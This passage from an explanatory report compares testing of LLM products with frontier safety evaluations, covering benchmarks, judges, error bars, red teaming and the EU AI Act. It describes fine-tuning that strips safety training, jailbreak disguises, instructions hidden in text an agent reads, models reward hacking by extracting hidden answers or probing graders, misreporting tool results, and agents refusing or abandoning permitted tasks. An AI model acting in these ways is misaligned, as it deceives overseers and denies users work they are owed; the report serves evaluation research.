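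Off-the-shelf benchmarks rarely suited the applications. Testers used them mainly to check customer-facing applications for offensive content, and sometimes for general risks such as insecure code. They seem to have used benchmarks on about five applications, although a wrong label in the pilot's chart makes the figure uncertain. Testing accuracy required questions about the deployer's own documents, which no public benchmark contains. Thirteen participants had trouble finding or producing suitable test data.

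Even the usual metrics needed an expert to interpret them. "Faithfulness", a common measure for applications that retrieve documents, can mean that the documents support an answer or merely that they don't contradict it. An invented detail might fail the stricter version and pass the looser one. A generic score for summaries may give every fact the same weight, but a doctor may consider a summary of a colonoscopy report useless if it leaves out the number of polyps, however good the rest is.

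According to the report, one belief that motivated the pilot was that work on the safety and capability of models is "necessary, but not sufficient" for reliable applications. The pilot didn't test that belief. IMDA and the foundation didn't seek access to the test results, so the report doesn't show how many applications failed, how badly, or whether the developers' own evaluations would have predicted the failures. It does show that 17 organisations with real products mostly chose to test for things that a frontier safety evaluation doesn't cover. The organisers had asked for tests of the whole application, though, and everyone who took part had presumably agreed that such tests were worthwhile.

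The report's counts are also slightly inconsistent. The text lists 14 testers who used LLM judges and 13 who used human reviewers, but the table reverses those numbers. For rule-based checks, the text gives ten and the table nine. Either way, most tests combined people with LLM judges, and the participants stressed that experts had to keep checking the judges.

Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, which is enough to find common faults but can't rule out rare ones. In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI claims that about 10,000 prompts give 99.99 per cent confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time. But if the trials are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To reach 99.99 per cent, a tester would need about 92,000 prompts for each type of risk.

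### Five risks and no universal pass mark

The pilot informed IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines published in January. The consultation draft covered four risks, and the final version added a fifth, bias in decision making. For each risk, the kit recommends output tests, which check what the application produces without looking inside it, and component tests, which examine its internal parts.

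| Risk | What the output tests check | What the component tests check |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Whether answers are right within the application's subject, and whether it avoids inventing answers outside it | The retrieval of documents |
| Bias in decision making | Whether outcomes differ between groups, and whether a decision changes when only a personal attribute does | The model, system prompt and input filters |
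| Undesirable content | What kinds appear, how often and how easily, and whether the application refuses too much | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | What kinds of sensitive data leak, how often and how easily, and whether the application refuses too much | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Resistance to attacks typed by the user and to instructions hidden in material the application reads | Input and output filters, system prompt |

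Output tests show whether customers are getting what they should, and component tests help explain why they aren't. Suppose the shop's agent retrieves the right policy 95 per cent of the time, reads it correctly 99 per cent of the time and carries out the refund correctly 97 per cent of the time. If a correct result requires all three and the errors are independent, the agent succeeds in 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 91 per cent, of cases. A model that never misread a policy would raise this to only 92 per cent. The shop would gain more by improving its document search, but neither the overall score nor the model's system card would show that.

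The kit lists public benchmarks that builders can use when their circumstances are common enough. It lists none for bias or data leakage, because what counts as fair depends on the decision and what can leak depends on the data the application can access. Several of the listed benchmarks, including tests on facts about Singapore and on its law, were still in development when the kit was published.

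IMDA also declines to set a universal baseline. A tool for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries, so each organisation has to set its own threshold. This is sensible, but it makes it hard for an outsider to interpret a company's claim that it followed the kit. Two companies could run the same tests, get the same score and reach opposite conclusions. A buyer would need to know the threshold, who chose it and why.

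### A pair of chatbots and an airline's search assistant

Few tests of real products have been published so far, and those tend to describe the method but withhold the scores. Goh and colleagues tested two chatbots for Singapore's government technology agency. They report no safety scores, but they say that the chatbots responded quite differently to the same kinds of attack because their configurations and contexts differed, and that the tests revealed risks the teams could address before launch.

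Their safety score is the proportion of prompts that get a safe response. What counts as safe depends on the product. An educational chatbot about biology, for instance, has to discuss medical matters, so the agency would exempt it from the tests for medical advice. A refund chatbot might need to refuse to discuss self-harm at all because its owner fears being liable, and a general safety filter could pass a kind and harmless reply that the owner didn't want. (Whether a refusal is really the best response to a customer in distress is another matter, and a shop would do well to ask someone qualified.)

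Goh and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a score. An application with a perfect score may still be risky, since the tests cover a limited set of attacks and the grader makes mistakes. An application may also be safe to launch despite a poor score, because measures outside the test, such as requiring users to log in, may make attacks much less likely. And a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless.

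A test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant examines how a product works in more detail. The assistant answers travel questions on the airline's website using documents from the airline's own databases. In *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, Resaro, an outside testing firm, describes how it assessed the assistant with IMDA. The airline had already tested the assistant internally and added safeguards. Both the airline and the testers considered wrong or incomplete answers the main remaining risk, since a traveller given wrong visa advice could lose a lot of money.

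Resaro assembled 2,800 questions. An LLM wrote about two-thirds of them, and the rest were variations on the airline's own test questions, with synonyms or misspellings added. For each question, an LLM broke the assistant's answer and the correct answer into separate claims, and a judge LLM compared the two lists. Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that the correct answer supports. Recall is the share of the correct answer's claims that the assistant included. The F1 score combines them:

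F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer about a trip contains four claims and the assistant makes three, of which two are right. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 2/4, and its F1 score is 4/7, or about 0.57. We can't tell from this score whether the wrong claim came from an irrelevant document or the model made it up. Resaro therefore also measured whether the assistant retrieved all the necessary documents, whether it retrieved irrelevant ones, and whether the retrieved documents supported its claims.

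A developer's evaluation could help with the last of these measures, since some models are generally more likely to make things up than others. But it couldn't show that the airline's search step misses the page on infant fares. User ratings wouldn't reliably show this either because, as Resaro points out, people who ask a question usually don't know the right answer.

The test also has gaps. It gave every claim the same weight, so a missing visa requirement counted no more than a missing detail about snacks. Resaro suggests running each question several times in future because the answers vary. It doesn't publish the results, so outsiders can learn how to run such a test but not how well the assistant did.

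### How a builder can undo a model's safety training

Besides adding faults of its own, the application can remove protections that the developer tested and reported. The most direct way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to teach a model their products, vocabulary or style.

Qi and colleagues (2023, cited by Goh and colleagues) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Afterwards the model complied with almost any harmful request. That requires bad intent, but fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safety behaviour of the models they tested, though less. A company could therefore weaken its model's safety behaviour by accident and see no sign of it in its quality scores.

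In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The resulting model behaved badly even in conversations unrelated to code. On open-ended questions chosen as likely to bring out the problem, it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect didn't appear when the requests in the training data said that the insecure code was for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Few companies would train on such data deliberately, but one that fine-tuned a model on its own old and careless code would have little reason to test it for hostility to humans.

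These experiments used older models, and newer ones may resist better. But a builder can't tell from the system card whether they do, because the developer tested the model before the builder changed it.

Builders can also weaken a model's safety without fine-tuning it. An, Zhang and Dredze found in 2025 that adding retrieval can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the model is safe on its own and the documents are harmless. With retrieval, the share of unsafe responses from Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

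Changed instructions can do the same. The best-known public example involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies publicly to people who mention it on the social network X, and on 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages there and praised Hitler. xAI apologised a few days later and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human.

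xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions, much as Anthropic later did with Claude Code's prompt. By its account, the lines led Grok to go along with extremist posts in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

If this explanation is right, a safety evaluation of the same model a week earlier, with different instructions, could have given a good result without helping to prevent the problem. The explanation comes from xAI, which has an interest in presenting the problem as a coding error and not as a flaw in its model. It also doesn't entirely rule out such a flaw, since many products ask for an engaging, informal tone and most models don't respond by praising Hitler. A better-trained model might have followed the instructions and still refused to do that, which gives some support to Cullen's view. But however much the model contributed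 to the problem, xAI needed to test the new combination of model and instructions before releasing it to the public.

### Who has to test what under EU law

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk AI systems, and complying with one set doesn't satisfy the other.

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model, except some that publish their models openly, must give the companies that build on it enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do. Providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its provider must then evaluate it, including with adversarial tests. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and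 report serious incidents. The required evaluations are roughly the frontier safety evaluations that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already run.

The duties for high-risk systems depend on what a product is for. They apply, for example, to systems that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide university admissions. Before selling such a system, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds defined in advance and suited to its purpose. The provider must also make sure the system is appropriately accurate, robust and cybersecure, and design it so that people can oversee it. A recruitment tool like MIND Interview's would fall under these rules if its maker offered it in the EU, even if someone else had thoroughly tested the model inside it.

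These duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for some systems, mainly AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

A company that builds on another company's model doesn't normally become the provider of that model unless it modifies it heavily. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, far more than a company needs to teach a chatbot its returns policy. The Commission expected few modifications to exceed the threshold.

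The fine-tuning experiments suggest that computing power, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and fine-tuning on 6,000 made GPT-4o hostile. Neither would take anywhere near a third of the computing power used in the original training. After such a change, the developer's evaluation would describe a model that behaves differently from the one in the product, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models wouldn't require the company that made the change to evaluate the model again.

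The rules on systems partly fill this gap. A company that builds a high-risk system and sells it under its own name is the system's provider. A company can also become a provider by putting its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or giving an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer that adapted a general chatbot to rank job applicants would therefore take on the provider's testing duties, even if it never changed the model's weights.

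The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the Act mainly requires the shop to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The model's provider has to assess whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check that the agent refunds the right order.

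## Which methods work in both settings, and which mislead when moved?

EU law gives model providers and makers of high-risk systems separate testing duties, but both can do much of their testing with the same tools. The online shop and a government institute might run the same software, and read transcripts and calculate error bars in the same way. Methods can mislead when a team copies them along with assumptions that held only in the old setting, for example that failures are common or that nobody is trying to cause them.

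### Test software

An evaluation in AISI's *Inspect*, an open-source library, has three parts. The dataset pairs each input with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for the grader. The solver is the code that turns an input into a result, and it can be anything from a single model call to an agent with tools. The scorer compares the result with the target, using text matching, an LLM judge or custom code.

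Both of this report's main examples fit this structure. The shop's dataset would contain refund requests, its solver would be the refund agent, and its scorer would check the database. For a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver is an agent with a command line in an isolated environment, and the scorer checks whether the agent found the flag.

AISI released Inspect in May 2024, and other government institutions now use it. METR has built its own evaluation platform on top of it. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research had run tens of thousands of samples on in-house software before it switched, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work. Inspect has also reached people who build products. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, describes a guest lecture that its creator, JJ Allaire, gave to a course on product evals. But the users Husain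 names, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are frontier developers, so the lecture is weak evidence that ordinary product teams have adopted Inspect.

The solver is the part that has to change. The shop should test the agent its customers use, with the same prompts, retrieval and tools, because a score for somebody else's powerful agent wouldn't measure the shop's own product. Inspect's "bridge" lets it do this by intercepting an existing agent's calls to its model, sending them to whichever model the team is testing and recording the exchange. A frontier evaluator often wants the strongest agent it can build, because it would probably underestimate the model if it tested only the shop's agent. AISI has an internal package of jailbreaking techniques, written as solvers, that a tester can insert before the model answers.

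Two well-made set-ups can give different results for the same model. When METR (2026) moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, and METR thinks both models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and agent code. o3's estimated time horizon was 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect, although the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap. Shared software makes a test easier to repeat, but two scores from Inspect are comparable only if the solvers and settings match.

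### Reading transcripts

Husain and Shankar report in *AI Evals* that they spent 60 to 80 per cent of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. Frontier evaluators have arrived at a similar routine. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) combine the practices of AISI, METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and others into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the transcripts, read some, sharpen the question, design a scanner (code or an LLM judge that searches transcripts for a pattern), check it against human labels and use the results. Like Husain and Shankar, they warn against skipping the reading.

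In their worked example, a model did worse than expected on a set of cyber challenges. The transcripts showed that the agent had sometimes called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The researchers then searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but the search missed some clear refusals because models refuse in many ways.

Pass rates can hide refusals, abandoned attempts and ignored instructions. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 transcripts of agents based on nine models attempting 71 cyber challenges. One agent refused in 10 per cent of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's misuse detector in 30 per cent. Several gave up on difficult tasks, with about 30 per cent of their messages saying something like "the task can't be solved". Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions told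 them to use one every turn.

These failures mean different things in the two settings. If the shop's agent refuses a valid refund, the customer doesn't get the money, so the run is a failure whatever the cause. If a model refuses a hacking task, the evaluator still doesn't know whether it could have done the task. Counting the refusal as a failure would make the model look less capable than it is. Leaving it out could also distort the result, because the model may refuse the hardest tasks most often. It is better to find a way round the refusal and run the task again.

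Evaluators also need to read successful runs. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly, and at models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones, because the model may have found an unintended shortcut. The shop could benefit from doing the same, since an agent might pass its refund tests because of data left over from an earlier run.

The rule for when to stop reading transcripts transfers less well. Husain and Shankar stop when new transcripts reveal no new kinds of failure, which works for common problems. But if a failure occurs in one transcript in 1,000, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The shop may accept missing a clumsy apology, but not a leak of customers' addresses.

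Moving transcript review from product evals to safety evals may also require a different reader. A head of customer support can recognise a bad refund. Cheating on a programming task is sometimes just as obvious, because the model describes what it is doing, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) warns that spotting it can also require familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code. Institutes increasingly combine human review with automated searches. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says the centre used AI tools to find and fix cheating in its own tests, and AISI used both scanners and expert readers to review every run after a security incident in one of its evaluations.

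### Simulated users

Anthropic uses an LLM to play the user both in its tests of support agents and in its "alignment audits", the long adversarial conversations mentioned earlier. The LLM can react to what the model says, which a fixed list of messages can't do.

The shop's simulated customers should resemble its real ones, some of whom lose their order number, ask about two parcels at once, or lose patience after a few messages. Anthropic's example of a refund test uses several graders to check that the ticket is resolved, the refund is processed, the agent shows empathy, and the conversation takes no more than ten turns. An LLM may well be more patient and articulate than a real customer, so the shop should compare the simulated conversations with real transcripts before trusting the score.

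An auditor doesn't need to be typical, so it can be far more persistent than any customer and keep trying whatever seems to be working. Suppose a model deceives the auditor in three of 1,000 conversations. This shows that the model can deceive a user under that kind of pressure, and the transcripts may help the developer find out why. It doesn't mean that three in 1,000 customers will be deceived, because the auditor chose its messages to provoke deception. Equally, the shop can learn very little about how the model would respond to a fraudster from a 94 per cent pass rate with honest simulated customers.

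### Red teaming

Red teaming came to AI from the armed forces and computer security. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to attack the model. As more companies built applications on such models, the practice spread to products. In January 2025, Microsoft's red team published lessons from testing more than 100 of the company's generative AI products. One product had an outdated video-processing component that attackers could have exploited no matter how well the model behaved.

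Many techniques transfer directly. A tester can take a request that the model refuses and disguise it as fiction, translate it or spread it over several messages. Goh and colleagues' attack templates served the same purpose in their tests of Singapore's chatbots.

The attacker's goal has to change, though. A typical frontier red-teaming set asks for help with weapons or malware, and the shop's model might refuse every request in it. A thief who wants a refund for a parcel that arrived will just say it didn't. The request doesn't look dangerous, so the model's safety training gives it no particular reason to refuse. The shop's red team needs to try false claims, requests for other people's orders, and instructions hidden in text the agent reads, such as a product review.

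Frontier evaluators risk a different mistake, treating a successful jailbreak as full elicitation. In the Q&A after his lecture, Allaire said that jailbreaks don't generally improve performance on tasks such as coding, where refusals aren't the main cause of failure. A model that has stopped refusing may still need further elicitation to show its full ability.

### Error bars

A product team comparing prompts and an institute comparing models both need to know whether a difference could be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an eval as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a suite has n independent pass-or-fail tasks and the pass rate is p, the standard error is:

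standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95 per cent confidence interval is the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Tasks often aren't independent. Suppose the shop takes 20 real requests and rewords each one ten ways to make 200 tests. At a pass rate of 80 per cent, the formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points. But if the agent always passes or fails all ten versions together, the shop has only 20 observations, and the standard error is 8.9 points. Miller recommends "clustered" standard errors, which account for how similar results are within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

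Comparisons become more precise if both versions attempt the same tasks. Suppose the shop's old prompt passes 160 of 200 tasks and the new one passes 172, an improvement of six percentage points. If the shop treats the two results as separate samples, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement runs from about −1 to 13 points, so there may be no improvement. But suppose the new prompt fixed 16 failures and broke four tasks that used to pass. Analysing the differences task by task gives an interval of about 2 to 10 points, which is good evidence that the new prompt is better. This analysis requires no extra tasks, and METR made the same kind of paired comparison when it switched software.

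Running each task several times also helps, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where task difficulty is evenly spread, two runs per task reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs reduce it by half. More runs can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of tasks. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour the team wants to measure.

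Miller's basic formula can fail badly on the small samples that frontier evaluators often have. If a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack, p is zero and so is the standard error, which implies no uncertainty about the result. As shown earlier, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

METR uses bootstrapping to see how much its time horizon estimates vary, repeatedly drawing new samples from its own results and recalculating the estimate each time. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average but accepts it for more complicated measures, and a time horizon is one. METR redraws families of related tasks as well as individual tasks and runs, which deals with the clustering problem. In January 2026 it increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate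 to 2.3 times.

An error bar accounts only for random variation in the sample. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It is also unclear what larger set the tasks for a dangerous capability are a sample from. The shop can draw next month's tests at random from this month's customers, but nobody has a list of possible cyberattacks to draw from.

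### One success or every success

The shop cares about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, while an attacker cares about pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If the shop's agent handles 98 per cent of refunds correctly and the results are independent, the chance that it gets 100 in a row right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

If a model completes part of a cyberattack on only 2 per cent of independent attempts, the chance that 100 attempts include a success is:

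1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 per cent

A success rate of 2 per cent would be far too low for a product but could be very useful to a criminal. It is also easy to miss, because an evaluator who made ten attempts would see no successes 82 per cent of the time.

The choice of measure reverses again for a safeguard, which, like the refund agent, has to work every time. A developer that reports only the share of single attempts blocked leaves out how often an attacker gets through at least once in repeated attempts, and how often the safeguard blocks them all.

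These figures depend on the attempts being independent, which they often aren't. The 2 per cent might be an average over 50 targets, where the model always breaks into one and never into the other 49. An attacker interested in one of the 49 would gain nothing from trying 100 times. But an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

If each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting the attacker permanently banned, the chance of ever succeeding falls from 87 per cent to about 29 per cent. A defender may therefore gain more from detecting failed attempts than from making each attempt slightly harder, provided the attacker can't open another account.

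The attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is easy in a capture-the-flag challenge, because the right answer gives access to the system. But a novice who asks a model for laboratory instructions 100 times may need weeks to try each set and may not be able to tell which are wrong. For that kind of threat, pass@100 could greatly overstate the danger.

### Why a good judge can fail on rare cases

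Suppose a company has an LLM judge that flags 90 per cent of bad responses and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of good ones. It runs the judge on a million responses, looking for a common fault in one case and a rare, severe one in the other:

| | Common fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses per million | 60,000 | 10 |
| Bad responses flagged | 54,000 | 9 |
| Good responses wrongly flagged | 940 | 1,000 |
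| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 0.9% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has so many good responses that even a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than true ones.

The judge can still help people find the rare cases. At five minutes each, a person could review all 1,009 flags in about 84 hours, far less time than it would take to read a million responses. But if the company automatically banned every flagged user, it would ban about 110 innocent people for each guilty one.

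Estimating how common the fault is would be harder still. The usual correction for a judge's errors requires an extremely accurate estimate of its false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 0.11 per cent and the company assumed 0.1 per cent, the corrected figure would be about 120 cases per million, 12 times too high. The 100 to 200 human labels that Husain and Shankar recommend for a product judge are too few for that accuracy. Even a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, ten times this one's, would have a 37 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 100 good responses.

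Real monitors can have much higher false-alarm rates. METR (2025) had staff and contractors review 2,690 runs by AI agents, and used those runs to test LLM monitors that look for cheating and deliberate underperformance. The best monitors caught 80 to 90 per cent of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the harmless ones. More than half of the reviewed runs were bad, so most flags would have been right. In a million responses with ten bad ones, the same false-alarm rate would produce 50,000 false flags. METR says there is "significant room for improvement" where an evaluator can accept very few false alarms. Most of the bad runs also came from models that METR had told to misbehave, often in obvious ways, so the monitors might catch a smaller share of unprompted misbehaviour.

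### Broken tests

Product evals and frontier safety evaluations both go wrong when the test is faulty. For example, METR's time-horizon suite once contained tasks in which models were told to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

Anthropic suggests that if a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. A product team will usually investigate, because it wants its agent to pass. A safety evaluator has less incentive to check, because a score of zero on a dangerous task is the result everyone hoped for. A reference solution is therefore at least as important in a safety test as in a product suite.

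Small score differences near the top of a flawed benchmark would mislead both a company choosing a model and an institute tracking dangerous skills. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 tasks in which models fix faults in real software. The audit examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. The share in the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI picked tasks with a high failure rate. If no honest solution can pass those 82, the highest honest score is about 84 per cent. The audit also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data, which can raise scores.

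### Scoring a model that cheats

A model may also pass a test by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026, when METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 50 per cent reliability, it detected more cheating than it had from any other public model tested with the same kind of agent (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it.

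The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

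METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, although METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

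How to score cheating depends on the decision the evaluation informs. A company that sells a coding assistant should count it as failure, because the customer gets software that passes the tests but doesn't work. An evaluator worried about cyberattacks should record it separately, because an intruder would also want to get hidden code out of a system. METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so a rate measured in one set-up may not hold in another.

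It isn't always clear whether a model has cheated. If a model found a loophole like the one Claude Opus 4.5 found in the flight-booking task, an airline's product team would have to decide whether to accept the new solution or write a rule against it. Until the team decided, the grader would have no correct answer to check against.

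## Can records of real product use predict how a new model will misbehave?

If the online shop is considering a new model for its refund agent, it can replay last month's conversations with that model and see what goes wrong. OpenAI does something similar with ChatGPT before it releases a model. In June 2026 Williams and colleagues described the method, called deployment simulation, and tested whether it can forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Three of them had published work on such "production evaluations" in December 2025, and the new study uses a slightly refined version of the list of misaligned behaviours from that work.

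### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
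4. The researchers add any important new kind to their list. They then freeze the graders by fixing the written criteria that an LLM judge applies to each behaviour.
5. The judges label the replies. The share they flag is the forecast of the behaviour's prevalence, or how often it will occur in real use.
6. After the release, the same judges label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

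Suppose the judges flag 50 of 200,000 regenerated replies for harassment. The forecast is then 25 per 100,000. If they later flag 30 per 100,000 real replies, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.2.

The forecast depends on random sampling, as do the shop's estimates of how common its failures are. Replaying conversations also saves work. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a developer can find more kinds of misbehaviour by simulating more traffic, without writing new tests by hand.

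The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how the conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and removed names and other identifying details. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have done work it hadn't. To judge those nine, the grader also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it replies.

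### Forecasts that came true and forecasts that didn't

A forecast is useful only if it beats easier methods, so Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two. One used OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the old one.

The first test was whether the simulation and the challenging prompts correctly predicted if a behaviour would become more or less common. It covered nine kinds of harmful content across three changes of model, giving 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54 per cent).

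The simulation's advantage on large changes is real but somewhat overstated. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the models and therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would have been right nine times out of ten and the challenging prompts seven. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times. A developer also learns which changes were large only after the release, so it can't count on 92 per cent accuracy for a new forecast.

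The simulation also forecast the rates themselves, and half of its forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the real rate, according to OpenAI. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are always hundreds of times more common than others, so last year's rates would probably correlate well with the real ones too.

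The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strictest test, and they include both impressive successes and bad mistakes. The rates below are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
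| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning says are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows why the method is attractive. The rate of lies about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly, while a forecast of no change would have been far too low. For invented facts, however, a forecast of no change would have been much closer to the actual rate than the simulation was.

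Williams and colleagues preregistered their tests by publicly filing the forecasts and scoring rules in advance. The score measured how surprising the real counts would be to someone who believed the forecast. The simulation scored better than the old rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if the simulation had no advantage, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three. The simulation's gain on lies about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on invented facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

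Against the challenging prompts, the simulation did better for six of nine behaviours, with a p-value of 0.047. That is just inside the usual limit of 0.05, but the researchers say that readers shouldn't treat it as confirmation. The history of the forecasts explains why:

| Version | p-value against old rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
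| Revised on 20 April, before anyone on the team saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after they had seen the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April revision followed improvements to the simulation. The last change corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three versions, but the only forecasts made before the release didn't clearly beat either alternative.

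Williams and colleagues reply that many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rates were hard to beat as forecasts. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate. This is a fair defence, since a developer most needs warning of big changes. But the simulation can also predict a large change that doesn't happen. Its forecast for calculator hacking implied a drop of more than four-fifths from GPT-5.2's real rate, and the behaviour became three times as common.

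### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

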